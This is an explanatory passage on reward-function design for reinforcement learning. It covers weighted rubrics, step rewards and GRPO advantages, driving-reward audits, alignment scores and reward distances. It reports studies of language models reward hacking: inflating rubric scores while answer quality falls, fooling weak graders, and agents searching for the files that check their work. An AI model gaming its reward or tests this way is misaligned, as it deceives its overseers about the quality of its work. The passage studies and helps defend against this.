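*Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained opponents to defeat already trained agents in simulated two-robot games. In two of the games, the winning opponent never stood up, but lay in positions that made the other agent stumble or act badly. The defeated agents had received extra shaping rewards early in training, but the paper attributes their defeat to the unusual observations the opponent produced, not to those rewards. The later attack in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) does not assume that the attacker knows the victim's reward function, so it cannot deliberately target a particular weight.

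*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) compared sparse rewards with dense rewards, which give feedback much more often, for agents that defend simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines. Sparse rewards produced better and less risky defenders. This is a reason to be careful with dense rewards in security, but no attacker in the comparison tried to bait the defenders. An experiment to test baiting would need to offer the same lure to agents trained with different sub-goal weights and check whether they start to accept it near the predicted threshold.

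## Weighted checklists and step rewards in training language models

Engineers who train language models with reinforcement learning set reward weights by hand in three main places:

- *Rubrics* are checklists for judging the answer to a particular prompt. Each item carries points, and a grader, usually another language model, decides which items the answer meets.
- *Step rewards*, also known as process rewards, score each step of a written solution and not only its final answer.
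- *Combined rewards* add up separate scores, for example for a correct answer, the required format, a length limit or the right use of a tool.

In all three, easy sub-goals can outweigh the final goal, as the checkpoint did for the delivery robot. A language model can also score well by fooling its grader into awarding undeserved points. The first fault has to be fixed in the weights and the second in the grader.

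### From points to training

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has five easy items worth 2 points each, such as reminding the user to drink enough water, and one essential item worth 5, telling the user to call an ambulance. An answer that meets every easy item but fails the essential one scores 10 out of 15, while an answer that meets only the essential item scores 5. The essential item is worth more than any other, but it would have to be worth 10 to match the five easy ones combined.

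The total usually enters training through an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the algorithm calculates an *advantage* for each one:

advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four answers score 10, 6, 5 and 4. The answer that scores 5 is the only one that tells the user to call an ambulance, which is the essential item, and it meets no other item. The average score is 6.25, so only the first answer has a positive advantage, and training makes the answer that mentions the ambulance less likely.

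Raising the essential item to 15 points would give that answer the highest score. But if no answer in a group meets the essential item, the answers differ only in their easy items, so their advantages are the same whether the essential item is worth 5 points or 500. The essential item's weight therefore has little influence while the model rarely meets it.

Designers can instead change how the items combine. With a *gate*, the easy points count only if the answer also meets the essential item. A stricter rule gives points only to answers that meet every item.

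| Answer meets | Sum | Essential item as a gate | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy items | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Essential item only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Essential item and three easy ones | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| All six items | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The all-or-nothing rule gives the most reward for improving the weakest item. Suppose the model meets each easy item 90% of the time and the essential one 10% of the time, independently. Raising the success rate on the essential item by one percentage point then adds nine times as much to the expected score as the same increase on an easy item, compared with 2.5 times under the sum. But only about 6% of answers score anything, so many groups contain no differences in score to learn from.

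### More points, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much damage a summed rubric can do. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical rubrics of 20 to 30 items. They then scored the model's answers on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. One score used detailed rubrics like those in training, and the other used physician-written items that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

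The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the physicians' score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character reply that failed both of the physicians' items. In models trained for three other domains, the corresponding quality score fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers could not explain.

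The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Training reward | Physicians' score | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of all items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with critical items tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items in groups, each all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
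| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were hardly any better, so length alone does not explain the fall. Grouping the same items without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The last row shows the study's own method, which rewrites the items as two to five broader requirements and adds conditions that make each one fail, such as delaying urgent care. Partial credit within these groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. In all the successful versions, no item earns points by itself.

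None of them brought the physicians' score back to its original level. Points still add up across groups, and answers grew from about 3,000 to 9,800 characters under the study's own method. Putting everything into a single group gave a similar physicians' score but a lower rubric score, and about two thirds of the groups of answers then received identical rewards.

The study attributes the problem to the sum rather than the weights, but it tested only one alternative set of weights. The critical items made up 13.5% of the total. If all items started with equal weights, the non-critical items still carried about three fifths of the available points under the new weights, so the new weights may not have reached the break-even value.

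The grader was probably a smaller part of the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced both scores in the table, so a difference between graders cannot explain why one rose and the other fell. However, a grader from the same family as the one used in training was more lenient. After training, it passed answers on nearly half of the physicians' items where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, up from about a quarter before.

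### Graders that award undeserved points

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two faults by having different graders apply the same rubric to the same answers, so any disagreement must come from the graders. When the training grader was a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected a growing share of the newly credited points. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

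About a third of the undeserved credits went to answers that met only part of an item with several requirements. The same grading error could affect gates and all-or-nothing groups, which depend on the grader noticing that one requirement is missing.

Even with the stronger grader, the rubric did not measure quality well. In medicine, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

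One possible reason is how the rubrics distribute weight. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check whether a statement is true or whether something is absent carried 8.6%. Leaving a quality out of a rubric gives it a weight of zero, so this fault is close to misweighting. The evidence is correlational because the study did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

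In *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the fault lay mainly with the grader. The team trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger model that cost 20 times as much to run scored the same answers to new questions. For the largest model in medicine, the training grader's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. In all six runs of this kind, its average late in training was 3 to 22 points below the peak.

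Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the items at each training step, using the same selection for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one item then earns points only some of the time. This improved the stronger grader's scores late in training in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline, but the largest model's science score still fell by 16 to 18 points.

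Randomly omitting rubric items is unlikely to correct wrong weights. On average, it reduces every item's contribution by the same factor, so easy items still outweigh an essential one. It is also less effective when items repeat a requirement. If two items express the same requirement and each is independently omitted half the time, at least one remains three times out of four. Yang and colleagues got better results by omitting similar items together.

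They also tested a method that gives more weight to items on which the answers in a group differ. Late in training, the stronger grader's score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that the method gives more weight to the items the model is learning to exploit.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score from a grader that can be fooled as the true quality plus a bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias during training. The bias might favour long or confident answers, for example. Changing the points for each checklist item would not remove it.

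### Adding up the steps of a solution

Step rewards can create the same incentive as a sub-goal that rewards an agent each time it is reached. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 2.6. Another solution has six plausible steps that restate the problem and make plans, scoring 0.6 each, followed by a wrong step that scores −0.9. Its total of 2.7 is higher than the correct solution's, and more planning steps would widen the gap.

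If each solution is scored by its weakest step, the correct one gets 0.8 and the padded one gets −0.9. An extra step can never raise the minimum, so padding cannot increase the score.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on human judgments of individual steps, then compared using the sum and the minimum of the step scores on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In one flawed solution from training, the step scores added up to 2.54. The sum gave positive credit to the first three steps, which only discussed how to approach the problem, and negative credit to the six that tried to solve it. The minimum gave negative credit to all nine. Models trained on the sum learned to discuss how to approach a problem without solving it.

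These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 training steps | about 30% |
| Minimum step score | 49.3% |
| Correct final answer only | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on the sum collapsed after only 25 steps. Since the same grader scored the steps under both rules, the early collapse came from the way the scores were combined. (The other trained models' figures are for their best saved versions.)

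The minimum did not protect against a fault in the grader. With step scores as the only reward, hacking returned around training step 270, and the model gave irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or no reply at all. The grader reads a solution from beginning to end, and it rated these openings highly without taking into account that nothing followed. The minimum probably made this easier to exploit, because stopping early does not lower a solution's score. The model now had an incentive to leave out steps instead of adding them, much like the termination bias of agents that end an episode to avoid penalties. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

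In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single reward, a language model's rating of each solution's reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, reached 44.0% in the first 300 steps. After step 600 it fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward rose to its maximum of 1. By then the model was producing memorised text unrelated to the question. Because there were no separate rewards to balance, the failure can only have come from the grader.

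Multiplying the rating by 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one prevented the collapse, because a program compares the answer with the known solution, and this check is much harder to exploit. But accuracy peaked at 46.7%, hardly better than the 46.3% from rewarding correct answers alone. Tan and colleagues then calculated a separate advantage for the quality of reasoning, comparing correct solutions only with each other, and added it to the advantage for correctness. Accuracy rose to 51.3%. The extra term distinguishes good solutions from careless ones even when every answer in a group is correct and the reward for correctness gives no signal.

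### Correctness and length

The clearest evidence about weights comes from rewards that a program can check. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A program scored both, so the models could not gain points by fooling a language-model grader. A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness score dropped.

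For a model with 7 billion parameters, lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

A break-even calculation makes the point more precise. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p* when it writes at length and *q* when it keeps to the limit. With a weight of *w* on length, a long answer earns *p* on average and a short one earns *q* + *w*. Short answers therefore win when

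*w* > *p* − *q*.

If a problem's success rate falls from 20% to 10% under the limit, the break-even weight is 0.1. A weight of 0.5, though only half the 1 point given for correctness, is five times the break-even weight, so the model earns more reward by keeping to the limit than by answering correctly more often.

A gate that gives the length point only to correct answers changes the condition to

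*w* > *p*/*q* − 1.

In the same example, the break-even weight rises to 1. The gate helps most on hard problems, where a short answer rarely earns the length point.

Liu and colleagues also changed how the advantage is calculated from the rewards. In a group of two answers, GRPO gives the same advantages to totals of 0 and 1 as to totals of 0 and 2, because it divides by the standard deviation. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so an answer that is better on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that is better on one and tied on the other. Separate normalisation also gives more credit for rare successes. If only one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage for correctness is almost 4, compared with about 1 when half are correct.

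These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with equal weights:

| Reward | Normalisation | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Correctness + length | Together | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Correctness + length | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Correctness + length only if correct | Together | 53.3% | 29.2% |
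| Correctness + length only if correct | Separate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only using both remedies together improved on the original accuracy, but more answers went over the limit than without the gate. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect with the gate.

Separate normalisation also helped when a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools. The model received one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Its average accuracy was 32.8% with separate normalisation and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of its outputs in the correct format was 80.7%, compared with 76.3% with GRPO.

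Normalisation has its own risk when the grader is unreliable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies random differences between answers of nearly equal quality. Leaving out the division gave better and more varied answers with a noisy learned reward, but made little difference with exact rewards for mathematics.

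### Telling the two faults apart

A designer can look for wrong weights before training begins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the change of about 1 point from a harmless paraphrase. A model could therefore drop the key advice, add a name and still increase its reward. Putting the same items in all-or-nothing groups removed the gain from the extra name.

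*RubricArmor* (2026) likewise repairs faulty rubrics before training, and presents this as a complement to remedies such as random omission. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting the wording of a rubric item from exploiting the size of its reward. It suggests comparing rubric scores with human preferences and with other rubrics to detect exploited wording.

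A grader that accepts wrong answers is harder to find, since the training record alone cannot reveal its errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without also risking correct ones. To overcome this limit, the paper checks whether some accepted answers are actually correct and uses the results to adjust training.

Recorded runs of language-model agents can help if they show an agent tampering with its tests. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small model to recognise hacking in command-line runs. Given one run with hacking and one without, it gave the hacked run the higher score 94.7% of the time. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning, this fell to 62.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A version trained without the reasoning reached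 76.3%. The commands that revealed hacking included searches for the files that check the agent's work.

Weights can be wrong without leaving any such trace. In the medical example, the answer that scores 10 out of 15 meets all five easy items, and the grader correctly awards those points. A detector that looks for cheating would find nothing, but adding up the points shows the problem.

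## Testing a reward function's ranking against people's judgments

Comparing the point totals of two answers, as in the medical example, is a test that works for any reward function. The designer writes down two runs that people clearly rank one above the other, calculates both returns, and checks whether the preferred run has the higher return. If it doesn't, the designer has found a ranking error without training an agent.

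### Comparing two runs

People would rank delivering the parcel above looping past the checkpoint, so the delivery robot's reward function passes the test at *c* = 4 and fails it at *c* = 5.

The test only requires people to say which run is better, which anyone can do, even though few could say how many passes through the checkpoint a delivery is worth. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes the test as one of eight "sanity checks" for reward functions.

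Designers more often train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it takes a lot of computation and can mislead. An agent may behave badly under a sound reward function because it learned poorly, or behave well under a faulty one. Suppose people rank three destinations X, Y and Z from best to worst, but the reward function ranks them X, Z, Y. The agent goes to X, and nobody notices the error until X becomes unreachable and the agent heads for Z, the worst of the three. Comparing the returns for Y and Z would have revealed the error at once.

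### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 of the reward functions contained shaping rewards and two more arguably did. These rewards encouraged habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping to one lane or steering straight. Such habits usually go with good driving, but they can work against it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

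They studied ten of the publications in detail and wrote to the researchers to fill gaps. Eight of the ten used shaping, but only two of those acknowledged it. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

The audit then compared two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that any appropriate group of people would rather leave the car parked. One of the ten tasks had no possible collisions. Of the other nine reward functions, seven gave the crash the higher return:

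| What the reward function mainly counts | Crash halfway | Parked |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along the route, at 1 per metre | 501 | 0 |
| Speed, with −10 for a crash | 601.5 | −50 |
| Speed, with −100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 |
| Speed and overtaking, with −10 for a crash | 673.9 | 0 |
| Distance from other cars and a target speed, with −50 for a crash | 174.8 | −3,711 |
| A target speed and path, with −1 for a crash | 599 | 25 |
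| Speed in a racing game | 532,980 | 0 |
| Arrival (+1), with −10 for a crash and −0.01 per step | −10.1 | −1 |
| Time and acceleration costs, with a crash penalty that rises with speed | −2,342 | −120 |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the last row, apparently by mistake. Its own formula gives −2,342, which also fits its later results.)

Most of the seven failures happen because the car earns reward on every step that it drives, while a crash brings a fixed penalty only once. In the second row, driving at the best speed earns 4.9 every tenth of a second after a small time penalty, so the car makes up for the crash penalty in about a fifth of a second. In the fifth row, the main cause is the large penalty for standing still.

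All seven reward functions that failed contain shaping, and neither of the two that passed does. This fits the idea that rewarding sub-goals distorts the ranking, but the shaping terms did not always cause the failure. In the first row, Knox and colleagues classify the penalty for straying into the other lane as shaping, but the failure comes from the reward for progress, which outweighs the crash.

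The count should exclude the racing game, which shouldn't have to meet the safety standards of a real road. Of the remaining eight reward functions, six fail. The returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume details such as the length of the route, often 1 km. They also generally assumed the most rewarding speed. But the gaps between the two columns are so wide that moderate changes to these assumptions would not reverse the order.

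They also left out discounting, although nearly all the teams used it in training. Discounting would not fix the first reward function. With γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second and a speed of 60 km/h, the progress before the crash still adds about 158 to the total reward, while any penalty for a crash 30 seconds away shrinks to 5% of its original size.

### Indifference points

A reward function can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still rank reckless driving above parking. To find out how much risk it allows, Knox and colleagues compare the parked car with a gamble between a successful drive and a crash. They look for the *indifference point*, the probability of success *p* at which the gamble and the parked car have the same return:

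*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*G*(parked) − *G*(crash)) / (*G*(success) − *G*(crash)).

Suppose a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Then *p* = 50/60, or five in six, so an agent gets a higher average return from driving than from parking if it crashes on fewer than one drive in six. If it crashes on one drive in ten, its average return is 4, so it should drive under this reward function, even though most people would want it to stay parked.

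The indifference point is easier to judge as a distance. At that point, a car completes five drives for every one that ends halfway in a crash, so it travels the length of 5.5 drives per crash. If each drive is 1 km long, the reward function ranks driving above parking for any car that travels more than 5.5 km per crash.

For the two reward functions that passed the first test, the limits were 0.11 km and 1.02 km per crash. Knox and colleagues compared these with a rough estimate of the distance per crash for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, based on police-reported collisions and a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol. A car at the stricter limit would crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers. The other seven reward functions have no limit, because they rank driving above parking even if every drive ends in a crash.

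A designer can also run the calculation backwards, from an acceptable risk to a crash penalty. Let parking return 0, let a successful drive of *L* km return *S*, and let people accept one crash every *D* km. If a crash halves the drive, as before, the return for a crash has to be at least as bad as

−*S* × (*D*/*L* − 0.5).

With *S* = 10, drives of 1 km, and the drunk teenagers' rate of roughly one crash per 2,000 km, a crash must have a return of about −20,000. The example's −50 is 400 times too small even by that low standard.

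The same method works for outcomes less serious than a crash. A natural way to reward progress is to count the share of the route the car completes. This measure gives the same average score to a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly choose the second service for their own commutes, so the measure misses something that matters to passengers.

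### Heavy penalties and learning to drive

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. In the example, a beginner that crashes on half its drives has an average return of −20. It would do better by staying parked, but then it would never learn to drive. If the return for a crash were −5 instead of −50, the same beginner would average 2.5 and keep practising.

Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty needed to encourage practice depends on how well the agent currently drives. A penalty that suits a beginner is too small for a better driver. At one crash in a hundred drives, a crash return of −5 lowers the average by only 0.15 compared with perfect driving, so the agent has little incentive to become safer. However, people's preferences for the finished car do not depend on the agent's progress.

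Knox and colleagues propose that the designer first write a true reward with the risk tolerance that people want on real roads, and keep it separate from the reward used early in training. Training then starts with a smaller weight on collisions and raises it to the true value as the agent improves. They suggest that starting from a policy that already drives fairly well would also help. They did not test these remedies, and they list a demonstration among the tasks for future research.

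### The other checks

Like the checks for shaping, the order of two runs and risk tolerance, a fourth check can show that a reward function is faulty. It looks for *loopholes* in the behaviour of a trained agent. The designer takes a run with undesirable behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two runs. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour.

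Knox and colleagues treat the remaining four checks as warnings that call for a closer look:

- **Missing outcomes.** If a reward function counts progress but not passenger comfort, the car may accelerate and brake harshly.
- **Double counting.** If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, the car pays twice for the same damage.
- **Incomplete descriptions.** Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.
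- **Trial and error.** All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward function until the agent behaved well.

### Scoring a whole ranking

A single pair of runs gives a yes or a no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn many such comparisons into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. (A trajectory is another name for a run.) A person ranks a set of runs, or gambles between runs, and the reward function ranks the same set by return. The score is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

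score = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

Here *P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

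Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with the driving returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Their fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, for an average return of 4. The reward function ranks the options as success, gamble, parked, crash. A person would probably rank the parked car above the gamble. Four options make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

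Ties matter for the delivery robot. A person would put run A first and tie runs B and C, since neither delivers the parcel. The score then depends on the checkpoint weight as follows:

| *c* | Order of returns | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, then B and C tied | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 4.48 | A and B tied, then C | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
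| 5 | B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The score is the same at *c* = 1 and *c* = 4, although *c* = 4 is much closer to the break-even value, because the score drops only when the order of the runs changes. A score can also be below 1 without a ranking error. The 0.82 here is below 1 only because the reward function ranks one run above another when the person ranks them as equal.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the score unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged if the runs in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for tasks that never end. Shaping changes a run's return by an amount that depends only on where the run starts, so the change cancels out between runs with the same start but can reverse the order of runs with different starts.

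### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. The task was set in a small grid with food and water in the corners. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so drinking is a sub-goal of eating. Earlier research had found that practitioners struggle to weight the two.

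Participants saw 12 runs in an order they believed came from an expert. They then repeatedly chose between two reward functions, with no further help, with the alignment score for each, or with the score and a plot of the two rankings. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward function spent more time without hunger. In one pair, agents avoided hunger for about 50 of 200 steps with one reward function and for fewer than 2 with the other.

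| Help given | Successful choices | Reported workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Score and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

The paper summarises these results as a 41% higher success rate and a workload 1.5 times lower, and reports that 82% of participants preferred having the score. Participants also tended to decide faster with it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the recorded times did not include ranking the runs.

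The study probably overstates how well the score works, because the "expert" ranking came from counting the steps without hunger, which was also the standard for a successful choice. It shows that practitioners can use a reliable ranking well, but not how well the method works when a person supplies the ranking and makes mistakes.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026) is a follow-up that used human judgments and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing attempt in each. The practitioners reviewed 15 of these pairs and adjusted their weights until they were satisfied. They all saw the returns for both runs in each pair, but only six also saw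 the alignment score.

Agents trained on the final weights from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it. The group with the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. Both groups could have counted the agreements themselves, so a single summary number seems to have helped. But the groups were tiny, and the results varied widely within them. Four people in the group without the score chose weights that produced no successful landings, while the fifth person's weights produced a 99% success rate. Success rates in the group with the score ranged from 0% to 100%.

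The individual results also show that a better score does not guarantee a better agent:

| Group | Alignment score | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Without score | 0.68 | 0% |
| Without score | 0.64 | 99% |
| With score | 0.62 | 100% |
| With score | 0.73 | 17% |
| With score | 0.81 | 99% |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.68 means the reward function puts 84% of the pairs in the right order. The remaining 16% may include the pair that determines the best policy. An agent may also fail to learn the best policy when the ranking is right, as happened on the grid with pits.

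The score did not save participants much work either. Those who saw it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't. Muslimani and colleagues therefore fit weights to the human choices automatically.

### Distances between reward functions

Other methods compare a reward function with a second reward function instead of with people's judgments. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's does not reliably show whether the two rank policies the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that multiplying every reward by a positive constant can move a reward function arbitrarily far from the original without changing its ranking of policies, while two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

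Gleave and colleagues address this with a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential-based shaping. For a step from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*, the adjusted reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + average of [γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where the capital letters *S*, *A* and *S*′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state *s*, it lowers the first term and the average for leaving *s* by the same amount. The second of these enters with a minus sign, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of steps, and converts it into a distance:

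distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and a positive scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC needs a reference reward, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that designers rarely have one outside artificial benchmarks. When no reference exists, they suggest comparing reward functions learned from different data or by different methods and looking for clusters, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs only a ranking from a person.

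Where a reference does exist, EPIC comes with a guarantee. The true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the proxy is at most

16*K* × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ).

*K* measures how much more often some step occurs under the best policies than in the sample. The guarantee is weak when γ is high or the sample misses common steps. At γ = 0.99 and *K* = 1, the factor multiplying the size and the distance is already 1,600.

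A small distance therefore doesn't rule out large errors. In the three-state example with *M* = 100 and ε = 1/50, a proxy reward of 5 at the sub-goal gives the worst policy the highest score. Yet the EPIC distance between the proxy and the true reward is only about 0.03 if all three states appear equally often as next states in the sample.

*STARC*, a later paper, proves that EPIC gives no upper or lower limit on the worst-case loss when the comparison covers all policies, not just the best ones. Skalse and colleagues propose distances that give both limits. These distances ignore all three of the safe changes listed in the first section, including moving reward between an action's possible next states, which EPIC does not ignore. To use them, however, the designer has to know how the environment responds to actions.

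*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also uses this knowledge, because EPIC can evaluate a learned reward function on steps unlike any in its training data, where the function's values are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that EPIC's adjustment leaves some of the shaping in place if the sampled current states and next states differ on average.

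### What ranking tests miss

A ranking test covers only the runs that someone thinks to compare. OpenAI's researchers could have compared a fast boat race with a slow one and found nothing wrong, because the problem was a loop they had not imagined.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show the same weakness in EPIC. The agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. When the sample of steps came from an agent that moved at random, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017. A reward function learned from comparisons between runs looked worse, at 0.069. Yet agents trained on the learned function earned a true return of −5.57, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward, while those trained on Mirage earned −30.4. A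 sample that mixed random and expert behaviour included the spot more often and raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend a varied set of runs, for example from agents only partly trained on different reward functions. The set does not have to be huge. In the hunger task, scores from 12 such runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200 runs, and using 25 runs raised this to 0.93. A small sample can therefore stand in for a large one from the same source, but both may lack the run that a capable agent will eventually discover.

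The tests also assume that people agree. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators may differ over how long a car should wait at a busy junction, even though they all think a parked car is better than a crash. If two people disagree on one of six pairs, a reward function without ties can score 1 against one person's judgments and 0.67 against the other's.

Majority votes do not always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three people rank three runs as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y. Two of the three put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. No reward function can match all three majorities, because if X's return is higher than Y's and Y's is higher than Z's, then X's is also higher than Z's. Muslimani and colleagues leave reconciling several experts to future work.

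A wrong order does not show how serious an error is, as Knox and colleagues say of their own test. The alignment score has the same limitation because it counts every pair equally. In the driving example, putting the gamble above the parked car gives a score of 0.67, and the car drives despite crashing once in ten trips. If the parked car instead returned 11, the only error would be to put parking above a successful drive. The score would again be 0.67, but the car would always stay parked. Indifference points come closer to measuring severity because they express an error as a number of crashes per kilometre, which people can compare with the risk they are willing to accept.

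## Tuning weights by trial and error

Most designers find reward weights by trial and error rather than by comparing returns on paper. They choose weights, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the weights and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way, as the teams in the driving audit had.

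A trial shows what a real agent does with the weights, which the designer can't work out by arithmetic. But each trial tests only one learning algorithm with one set of settings, and the designer still needs a reliable way to judge the result.

### An agent that must drink before it can eat

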